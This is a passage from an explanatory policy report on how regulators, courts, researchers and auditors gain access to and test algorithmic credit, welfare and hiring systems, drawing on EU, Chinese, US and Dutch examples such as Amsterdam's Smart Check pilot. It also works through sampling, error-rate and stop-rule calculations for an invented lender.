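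Job applicants may lose out in the same way. The memo presumes that screening software is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But in August the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Even where the duty applies, outsiders can learn little about whether it works. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies select from a list the steps they have taken to gather and use feedback. It does not have them state how many reports they received or what they changed in response.

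## Disclosing the system to a regulator or court alone

Agencies and companies that tell the public little about their AI may still have to disclose its details to a regulator. They may have to prepare those details before anything goes wrong, hand them over when an authority asks, or submit them when someone disputes a claim that the details are secret.

### Details prepared in advance

China requires companies to give the state details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Under its 2022 rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a company must file these details within 10 working days of starting the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display on its website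 or app.

Under these rules, officials issue the number if the file is complete. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes a stricter practice, in which the filing amounts to approval before launch. Companies without it may be unable to offer their services, and some app stores refuse new apps that lack a number. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing. Later rules extended the system to AI-generated images and chatbots, and by November 2025 it held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations.

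China's algorithm registry gives the regulator far more than the public can see. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found from the registry's user manual that companies must name every data set they trained on, state where it came from, and upload an assessment of the algorithm's security, but apparently do not have to hand over code. The public gets a few lines in a downloadable Word file. The public entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, gave a description an outsider could have guessed: the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction.

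It is unclear how closely officials read the full files. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can verify such detailed submissions. The 5,822 entries accumulated over about 39 months, or about 150 a month, so spending one day on each would have occupied seven officials full time. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator. A company that files false information can lose its filing and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly €1,200 to €12,000).

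The system also serves the state more than the people affected by algorithms. An earlier draft of the rules banned companies from labelling users with discriminatory or biased tags, but the final version dropped the ban. A Chinese courier might benefit if an official questioned the algorithm that assigns deliveries, but would have no way of knowing whether one had.

In the UK, by contrast, central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, and anyone can search them. But no regulator reviews the records, and a department that fails to publish one can still use the tool. About 80 records had appeared by 2025.

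The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*. A provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Providers must keep the documentation available to the authorities for 10 years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance, so the file may go unread unless an authority asks for it.

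The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to describe the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from, and which changes the provider has made. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The invented lender would have to record something like its 10.5% and 2.7% rates of wrong refusal in this documentation. However, it would measure these rates itself, and could choose groups or methods that hide the difference.

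### Details handed over on request

Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need, carry out audits and enter premises. These powers apply to simple scorecards as well as neural networks. An operator that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 54(2), the authorities' staff must keep confidential information secret, even after they leave.

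The AI Act adds more specific powers over high-risk systems. Under *Article 74*, a national market surveillance authority can obtain the documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system, remotely if necessary. For a bank or other regulated lender, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance with the Act, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documentation have failed to settle the question.

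This order makes sense, since rerunning applications usually reveals more about a model than reading its code. But a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its trained parameters, which the article does not mention. A provider could argue that these count as source code and insist that the authority try everything else first. An authority can avoid that argument by asking for a working copy to test.

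The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, but credit-scoring providers do not need to have the documentation until 2 December 2027. Until then, a financial supervisor may ask for a file that the lender has not written. The data protection authority can still use the GDPR powers it had before the AI Act.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also get the documents. Since the 2026 amendments, they request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or operator if necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination took place, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* lets the equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. A refused applicant therefore has an indirect route to an expert test, by complaining to the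 equality body, which asks the financial supervisor, which asks the lender.

Everyone along that route must keep the lender's secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* extends the duty of confidentiality to all parties involved in applying the Act and names intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), trade secrecy claims will probably still make enforcement harder.

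### When an applicant disputes the secret

An Austrian phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract, and CK got no further explanation because Dun & Bradstreet claimed a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise such a secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. Someone has to weigh the interests in each case, and the person must not be left with no information.

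An operator that claims some of the information is protected must hand that information to the competent supervisory authority or court. The claim itself triggers this duty, and the applicant does not have to show that the claim is false.

The authority can then check whether the information meets the three conditions for a trade secret in the Trade Secrets Directive. If it does not, there is no trade secret to weigh against the applicant's right to know.

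It should also check that the explanation the person received is true. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court could do both checks on material that only it could see. The Court of Justice did not set out a test of truth. An authority should still check, because a lender has no legitimate interest in keeping a false explanation, and the authority may be the only body outside the company that has both the explanation and the means to test it.

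The Court relied on an earlier ruling that let a judge release all or part of such material to the other side, as long as the release does not go beyond what the person needs for an effective remedy. The judge therefore has to weigh what CK could do with each item against how much a competitor could gain from it. The Vienna expert's list of what CK needed shows how a partial release could work, though the Court of Justice did not divide the material this way.

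| Item on the expert's list | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CK's own data | CK | She can spot mistakes, and the right of access covers her data anyway |
| The value assigned to CK on each factor | CK | It shows what counted against her but reveals little about other customers |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | CK sees her own range and the next one up | She learns how close she was, while the full scale stays secret |
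| The formula | The authority or court | The Court held that a complex formula alone would not be an intelligible explanation |
| Other people's scores under the same rule | The authority or court, or CK with identities removed | They help to test the explanation, but they are other people's data |

Under Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, people can ask for a review of decisions made solely by software, and the operator must explain the criteria and procedures it used, except for trade secrets. If the operator withholds information as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is weaker than the EU rule because the authority can decide not to act. The audit is also limited to discrimination, so it would not help someone who was refused a loan because the lender had merged two people's files.

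Under the Trade Secrets Directive, a judge in a lawsuit over stolen or misused trade secrets can limit who sees the documents, restrict hearings and publish a redacted judgment. But the group with access must include at least one natural person from each party, along with the parties' lawyers. Everyone involved must keep the secret after the case ends, unless the court finds that it was never a trade secret or the information becomes generally known.

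A company accused of stealing a scoring formula can therefore send someone to read it, while a customer rejected by the same formula may never see it. The rule does not directly cover cases like CK's, and the Court of Justice did not extend it to them, but national courts could still take the same approach. A rejected applicant who signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the file in a judge's office is unlikely to use the formula to compete with the credit agency.

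### What an authority needs to test a system

An authority that wants to check a model for itself needs most of the following from the operator.

| What the authority needs | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| A working copy of the model, or remote access to it | Change one fact in an application and see whether the result changes |
| Earlier versions, with the dates of each change | Test the version that made the disputed decision |
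| Logs of inputs, scores and results | Confirm that the copy behaves like the system in use |
| Training and test data | Look for groups that the data leave out, and for past decisions that were unfair |
| Application files, including refusals | Reassess a sample and find errors the operator did not count |
| Error rates by group, with the method | Compare the operator's figures with its own |
| The letters the operator sent | Check whether the reasons in them are true |

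Documents alone are not enough, because the operator wrote them and they may be out of date. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection law, gives the example of a hospital whose documents do not mention that it has changed the model behind a diagnostic tool. The regulator might then order safeguards that are irrelevant to the new model.

A copy supplied for testing can also be misleading. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An authority can check a copy of a credit model against logs of the real system's decisions. If it reruns 500 logged applications through the copy and gets the logged result every time, it can be 95% confident that the copy would differ from the real system on fewer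 than 0.6% of applications. With a language model, it would need to run each case several times.

Next, the authority can check the error rates. Suppose the smaller group makes up 20,000 of the lender's applicants and the lender refuses 8,000 of them, 1,400 wrongly. It refuses 22,000 applicants in the larger group, 1,600 of them wrongly. If officials reassess 300 refusals from each group, they can expect to find about 52 wrong ones in the smaller group and 22 in the larger. If the two groups had the same error rate, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such samples. At 30 minutes a file, the check takes 300 hours.

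The documents, logs and letters take another 200 hours, which brings the total for one lender to 500 hours, or almost a third of an official's working year. An authority with five analysts could test 16 systems a year if the analysts did no other work. Starting late makes the work harder, because the AI Act generally requires operators to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months. An authority that receives a complaint should therefore first order the operator to preserve its logs.

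### What authorities have done with their access

New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, used this kind of access to investigate Apple Card. In November 2019 a software entrepreneur complained online that the card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The department obtained records from Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. It explained that spouses who share their money can have different credit records, and it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

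No customer could have done that analysis, and the public got a reasoned answer without seeing the model. But the answer took 16 months, and sceptics still can't repeat the analysis.

In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had looked at lenders' credit-scoring models, some with more than 1,000 inputs, and had used publicly available tools to build alternatives. Some of these appeared to reduce the disparities between groups while predicting about as well. An applicant who is given an explanation cannot make this comparison, because it takes expertise and access to the model. The bureau did not name the lenders, so customers could not tell whether the finding concerned their own refusal. Three months later, the bureau's new leadership planned to cut examinations by half and told staff not to pursue lending bias on statistical evidence alone.

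The Dutch data protection authority investigated the childcare benefits office after press reports. In 2020 it found that the office's risk model had used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as an indicator, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. An official with access to the list of indicators could have noticed the use of nationality much earlier. The authority had the power to ask for the list but did not do so in time to protect the families.

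An inspectorate that can only advise has little leverage to get its findings acted on unless the public knows about them. In 2018 Sweden's Social Insurance Inspectorate, which has only an advisory role, concluded from the benefits agency's own data that a model for choosing which claims to investigate did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis and went on using the model. In 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data that the inspectorate had obtained and found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree.

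In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because the company had not ensured that the system ranking its couriers was accurate and fair. It also ordered Foodinho to make changes. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 couriers' data. The second fine suggests that an authority has to test a system again after ordering a correction.

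### Whether disclosure should stop at the regulator

The best recent case for limiting disclosure to regulators is *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026), by the data scientist Eli Talbert in The Regulatory Review. Talbert separates "audit transparency", which opens a system to regulators, from "operational transparency", which shows the decision criteria to the people it judges. Loan applicants who know the criteria can satisfy them without becoming better borrowers, and they can adapt faster than the lender can revise its model. Talbert considers this risk serious when people have strong incentives to game the system, can work out how the inputs affect the result, and are judged by a measure that differs from the outcome it stands for. In such cases, Talbert wants regulators to see the system and the public to see much less.

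Credit scoring is one of Talbert's main examples, because an industry exists to raise people's scores without making them more creditworthy. But American lenders still rely on scores after decades of giving reasons for refusals, so lenders can tolerate a good deal of disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg's test for gaming suits credit better, because it is applied to each disclosed item separately.

Disclosure to a regulator alone protects the operator's investment, though this protection may be worth little, since competitors could hardly copy the system anyway. Expert scrutiny is a better argument for it. An applicant who received the lender's full model and 100,000 files could do nothing with them, while the American bureau's examiners used comparable material to build fairer models. Talbert also proposes that operators report statistically significant differences between groups to the regulator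 before complaints reveal them. The invented lender would then have to report its gap itself, and the authority could spend its 500 hours on lenders whose reports look implausible.

Talbert accepts that all this depends on the agency's ability to interpret what it receives. Few agencies can match the salaries that AI companies pay analysts. An agency may also come to see the problem as the industry does, especially if it relies on the company's engineers to explain the system and its own staff hope to work there later. Outsiders ordinarily notice such capture by comparing the agency's decisions with the evidence, which they cannot do when the evidence is confidential.

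Some people want public disclosure because agencies fail. Talbert replies that it would shift enforcement to people with no accountability for the outcome. This seems too dismissive, since CK's case reached the Court of Justice only because CK sued again after the City of Vienna had sided with the company.

Even a competent and independent authority does not know the applicant's circumstances as she does. Suppose the lender has a secret rule that lowers the score of anyone whose address is registered as business premises, because fraudsters often use such addresses. The authority tests the rule, finds that the model applies it correctly and approves the lender's explanation. The applicant lives in a flat above a bakery, and her address is registered as business premises. She could show with a rental contract that she lives there, but nobody has told her that her address lowered her score,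 and the authority has no reason to ask her about it.

The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained partly on secret evidence. Special advocates could see the evidence and argue on the suspects' behalf, but generally could not discuss it with them. The court held that the suspects still had to receive enough information about the allegations to give the advocates effective instructions. A refused borrower has much less to lose than a detainee, but a lender also has much weaker reasons for secrecy than a government protecting its informants.

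Under this approach, the lender would tell the applicant in the flat above the bakery that her address lowered her score because the register lists it as business premises. It could disclose the size of the deduction and its other fraud rules only to the authority. Talbert would allow people to know the general categories of information a system used, in this case "address". She might then check that the lender had the right street and house number, find that it did, and give up.

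### Researchers and auditors

Letting more people see the details under strict conditions would ease the shortage of official staff and make capture harder to hide. The EU has tried this with researchers under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Finally, Access* that one provision lets researchers study publicly available data and another lets them request non-public data, such as logs of what users saw and records of moderation decisions.

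A researcher who wants non-public data needs vetted status from a national regulator. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a summary by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, researchers must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results. They get only the data they need to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures against those risks. A platform can object that access would expose its trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

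Researchers have been able to apply for access to platform data since 29 October 2025 (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules in the Digital*, 2026), but results have come slowly. National regulators were beginning to assess the first applications in February 2026 (Brandstätter, *EU’s platform data-access system enters crucial test phase*, 2026). In March, Goanta and Iamnitchi described their own failed request in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) and invited other applicants to share their experience in a survey. In May, the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

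The Commission has enforced the provision on public data more visibly, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. By spring 2026, the vetting procedure had produced no result as clear.

A lender with 100,000 applicants does not fall under Article 40, but a financial supervisor could copy the idea. Talbert points to the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved researchers work in a secure environment with confidential data that are not released to the public. A researcher could test the lender's model for the postcode problem at a similar centre and publish the size of the effect without the formula. But researchers choose their own questions, so a supervisor cannot count on them to test every lender.

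Auditors can work through the lenders one by one. Talbert wants independent auditors with the authority to inspect proprietary models, and the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an audit every year. Since 2023, New York City has required an audit of software that substantially assists hiring decisions, and employers must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. Each employer decides whether its software is covered, so the others were not necessarily breaking the law, and outsiders cannot easily tell.

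An auditor whom the lender chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may lose them the next contract. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can avoid this problem by ordering an investigation by an outside expert, called a skilled person, whom it can choose itself while the firm pays. If the invented lender had to pay such an expert €100 an hour for the 500 hours of tests, the audit would cost €50,000, or 50 cents per application.

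The expert could then publish the lender's error rates and answers to questions that applicants cannot settle themselves, such as whether the lender's letters are true and whether an applicant's postcode affects the result. The authority should still repeat a few of the tests itself each year and change the expert regularly, because a lender and an expert who have worked together for a decade may both have stopped looking for the same fault.

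## Testing whether the measures work together

An auditor who checks each safeguard separately can find them all working while most of the wrong refusals still stand, so it is better to follow the errors through the safeguards in order. The invented lender wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year, and the quick form of prior review corrects 600 of those refusals. Of the remaining 2,400 people, 10% (240) ask for a review, and reviewers correct 70% of those refusals (168). The other 2,232 wrong refusals, or 74% of the original 3,000, still stand.

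The calculation is 3,000 × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.70) = 2,232. It assumes, probably optimistically, that errors the first reviewer misses are as easy to correct as any others. If later reviewers corrected only half of the errors brought to them, 2,280 would stand. Safeguards can also weaken each other. A letter that mentions a staff check may persuade people that asking again is pointless. If that cut requests from 10% to 5%, 2,316 errors would stand.

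### Which improvement helps most

The lender can change one rate at a time and see how many wrong refusals are left.

| Change | Wrong refusals still standing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,232 | |
| Prior review catches 30% of errors instead of 20% | 1,953 | 279 |
| The model makes 2,700 errors instead of 3,000 | 2,009 | 223 |
| 20% of wrongly refused people ask for a review instead of 10% | 2,064 | 168 |
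| Reviewers put right 80% of the errors people bring them instead of 70% | 2,208 | 24 |

Training the staff who handle requests helps least, because 2,160 of the wrongly refused people never make one. Prior review helps most because it reaches everyone, and the lender can improve it without spending more. The selective plan, in which staff read fewer files but judge them before seeing the score, corrected 875 errors in the same 5,000 hours. Letters that list the facts the software used prompted 600 of the 3,000 wrongly refused people to make a request, the 20% in the table. With both changes, about 1,830 wrong refusals would remain.

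When a review exposes a fault, looking for other people affected by it could do more than anything listed in the table. At the rate assumed earlier, it would correct about 500 more refusals. An inspector should therefore ask early what the lender does after a review goes against it.

The totals also don't show who benefits. Suppose prior review catches 20% of the errors in both groups of applicants, but 15% of wrongly refused people in the larger group ask for a review and only 5% in the smaller one. The lender then still wrongly refuses 1.9% of eligible people in the larger group and 8.1% in the smaller. Both rates are lower than before the safeguards, but the smaller group's rate has gone from 3.9 to 4.2 times the larger group's.

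Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, followed a real system through its stages in this way when it examined how the Dutch education agency DUO chose which students to check for misuse of grants. It compared students with and without a migration background in the risk profile, the manual selection by staff and the objections, and measured how far staff followed the algorithm. The national statistics office supplied the data on background. For operators without such data, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used the same system to test a tool that looks for bias without information on anyone's group. Although DUO's algorithm was a simple set of rules, it contributed to indirect discrimination between 2012 and 2023.

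Such audits are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system from end to end, found few independent evaluations of systems in use at public agencies.

### Sampling refusals that nobody contested

The lender's ordinary records contain the 600 corrections and the 168 successful reviews, but not the errors that remain uncorrected. To estimate how many remain, the lender has to reassess some of the roughly 26,000 refusals that nobody contested. A computer should pick 400 of them at random, because a manager asked for typical files will tend to avoid the awkward ones.

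If 32 of the 400 prove wrong, the error rate is 8%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400), or 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5.3% and 10.7%, which means roughly 1,400 to 2,800 wrong refusals. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

A simple random sample includes few files from small groups. The smaller group accounts for 8,000 of the 30,000 refusals, so only about 107 of the 400 files would be theirs. Drawing 200 from each group makes the comparison fairer, but the lender then has to weight the two results by each group's number of refusals to get the overall rate.

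American states already check refusals without waiting for complaints. They review cases in which a household lost or was denied food stamps, and *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, from FNS, the federal agency in charge, gives the results. In fiscal year 2023, 44.5% of cases contained some error, up from 23% in 2016. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and the notice was inaccurate in 18% and unclear in 15%. These figures combine errors by staff and computers, so they don't measure the effect of automation. They show why a lender should record wrong decisions and wrong letters separately, since a correct refusal can come with a false reason.

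### Who should judge the sample

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the people who challenge a bank's models need enough expertise to criticise them, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get something changed. The guidance is not binding, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and leaves out generative AI, but these criteria fit any operator. For the lender, they suggest using two experienced loan officers who had no part in the refusals and do not report to the team that built the model. An inspector should add its own judge for at least some of the files.

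Each judge should apply the lender's written criteria without seeing the score or the other judge's answer. The lender should mix in some approved applications, as in prior review.

Suppose both judges agree that 24 of the 400 refusals were wrong and disagree about another 24. A third judge, who also decides without seeing their answers, finds eight of the disputed refusals wrong, which gives the 32. The lender should publish both the resulting rate of 8% and the range, which runs from 6% if every disputed refusal was right to 12% if every one was wrong.

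The judges agreed on 94% of the files, but most refusals are easy to judge. Of the 48 files that at least one judge called wrong, they agreed on only half. If the disputed files have something in common, such as seasonal income, the criteria are probably unclear and the lender should rewrite them. The applicants in the disputed files deserve a fresh decision in the meantime, because two competent judges could not agree that the refusal was right.

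Judges make mistakes too. If they wrongly object to 2% of sound refusals, that alone accounts for seven or eight of the 32.

### Warning signs between samples

A sample of 400 files takes about 400 hours if two judges each spend 30 minutes on every file, so most operators will draw one only once or twice a year. Between samples, they can track figures that their systems already record.

| Sign | What it may mean | A harmless explanation | How to find out |
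|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers change fewer than 1% of refusals before they go out | Staff approve whatever the software decides | The model makes few errors | Plant wrong cases in the queue |
| Staff spend seconds on each file | Nobody reads the evidence | Some files fail a plain rule, such as a minimum age | Compare times by type of file |
| Few people ask for a review, and reviewers reverse most of the refusals | The letters or forms deter people, and many wrong refusals stand | Applicants send documents they had left out | Record the reason for each reversal, and sample uncontested refusals |
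| One group has more errors, fewer requests or fewer reversals | The model or the review procedure disadvantages that group | The numbers are small, or the groups' circumstances differ | Sample each group and follow its errors through every stage |

The 1% in the first row comes from the lender's figures. Reviewers who catch 20% of the errors and wrongly approve 2% of the sound refusals change 1,140 of 30,000 decisions, or 3.8%, so a much lower rate needs explaining.

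Comparing two figures often shows more than looking at either alone. If reviewers change 1% of refusals before they go out and 22% when applicants ask for a review, either the applicants are sending in strong new evidence or the first check is ineffective. The recorded reasons for the reversals will usually show which. If a sequential test detects an unusual share of problem reports from one group, that is a reason to sample that group early.

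None of these figures should become a target. If a manager rewards reviewers for changing 4% of refusals, they will change 4%, and some will choose which ones at random.

### When to stop the system

The lender should write its limits down before launch, because a manager who sees a bad figure first will find reasons to set a looser limit. It also needs to name someone who has the power to stop the system and whose bonus does not depend on loan volume.

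Some limits can work automatically, like the circuit breakers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend. On an average day 274 people apply and the software refuses 82. With that many applicants, chance alone would push refusals above 112 less than once in a generation, so the software could stop sending refusals at 112 and pass the files to staff. The mix of applicants also varies, so the lender should check the limit against past data.

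A limit on total refusals misses faults that affect few people. In the earlier example of the misread bank statements, the bank served 6% of applicants, about 16 a day. Even if the software refused all of them, the day's refusals would rise only to about 94. The lender needs separate limits for each bank and each group, with refusals counted over a week or more.

The lender also needs a limit for the sample, such as at most 5% of uncontested refusals being wrong. If staff find 32 errors in 400 files, the estimated error rate is between 5.3% and 10.7%. That whole range is above the limit, so the lender should stop using the system. With 28 errors, the range is 4.5% to 9.5%, and the result is unclear. One rule would let the system run while staff judge another 400 files. A stricter rule would let it run only if the whole range is below 5%, which allows at most 13 errors in 400. The stricter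 rule shifts the burden of an unclear result from the people affected to the organisation running the system, so it suits decisions that nobody can undo later, such as refusing medical care.

A limit should also be one the operator would act on. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of 1% or less for errors in food stamp refusals. The national error rate two years earlier was 44.5%, so the goal is hardly a point at which an operator would stop.

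A low error rate does not make an unlawful criterion acceptable. If changing only an applicant's postcode turns a refusal into an approval, and the postcode is a proxy for ethnic origin, the lender should stop deciding applications this way the same day.

Stopping the model is much easier if the lender has a replacement ready. If staff had to decide all 30,000 applications the model would refuse, at 30 minutes each, the lender would immediately need more than nine full-time employees. It could instead switch overnight to the simpler scorecard from its original comparison, which would wrongly refuse about 17 more applications a month. It should then reassess everyone refused since the fault began, and restart the model only after taking a new sample.

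### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested its model for spotting faulty welfare applications more thoroughly than most public bodies test theirs, and stopped it after a live trial. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications go to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them justified.

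Smart Check's problems did not come from complexity or secrecy. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city gave the code to journalists on request. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. Staff also received training against automation bias.

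Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on past applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports analysed the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

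The city had to choose a measure of fairness. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the original model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. The city compared the 177 with the 137 because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly, and on that measure the model disadvantaged non-Dutch people. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so on that measure the model disadvantaged Dutch people. When groups differ in how many applications really need investigating, no adjustment can remove every such gap at once. Operators should therefore choose and justify their measure before they see the results.

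To correct the bias, the city gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others. It sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. With so few applications, chance may have contributed to the gaps. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same files alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the flagging threshold was too low, since more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants.

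In late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In effect, Amsterdam applied the stricter halt rule and counted the doubt against the model. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

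An explanation of any single flag would have been accurate. A woman could have learned from it that her assets and earlier benefits raised her score, but only a comparison of outcomes could show that women were wrongly flagged more often.

The decision to stop also had a weakness, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own test had found biased. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and better accuracy among its advantages and omits the pilot's results.

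Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records with the journalists auditing its model, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports had to place some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. To help inspectors reproduce its results, an operator should keep every version of its model together with the exact data used to test it.

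### The 2027 checks on recruitment software

Employers who screen candidates with software can expect questions from regulators in 2027. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint action for that year. The EDPB says the authorities will look at tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. They will focus on the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software and the related right of access, which covers the explanation that CK won in the Austrian case.

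Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that Spain's data protection authority issued a warning to a company that planned to use AI to score and rank CVs. The company had described the AI as a support tool, and many employers will likewise answer that a recruiter makes the final decision. The authority said that the person deciding must be able to assess the score critically and reach a conclusion that the score has not determined in advance.

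An employer can prepare by working out how many candidates the software rejected before anyone opened their CV, how long recruiters spent on the rest, and how often they chose someone the software had ranked low. It should also keep copies of what it told candidates who asked for an explanation. The Board has not announced plans to measure how many rejections were wrong, so the employer has to check a random sample of them itself.

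Authorities take part voluntarily. Twenty-five joined the 2026 action on transparency, and they could contact organisations either to enforce the law or just to gather facts, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Back In The Spotlight* (2026). If an authority stays out next year, candidates in its country can still complain to it, if they know that software rejected them.
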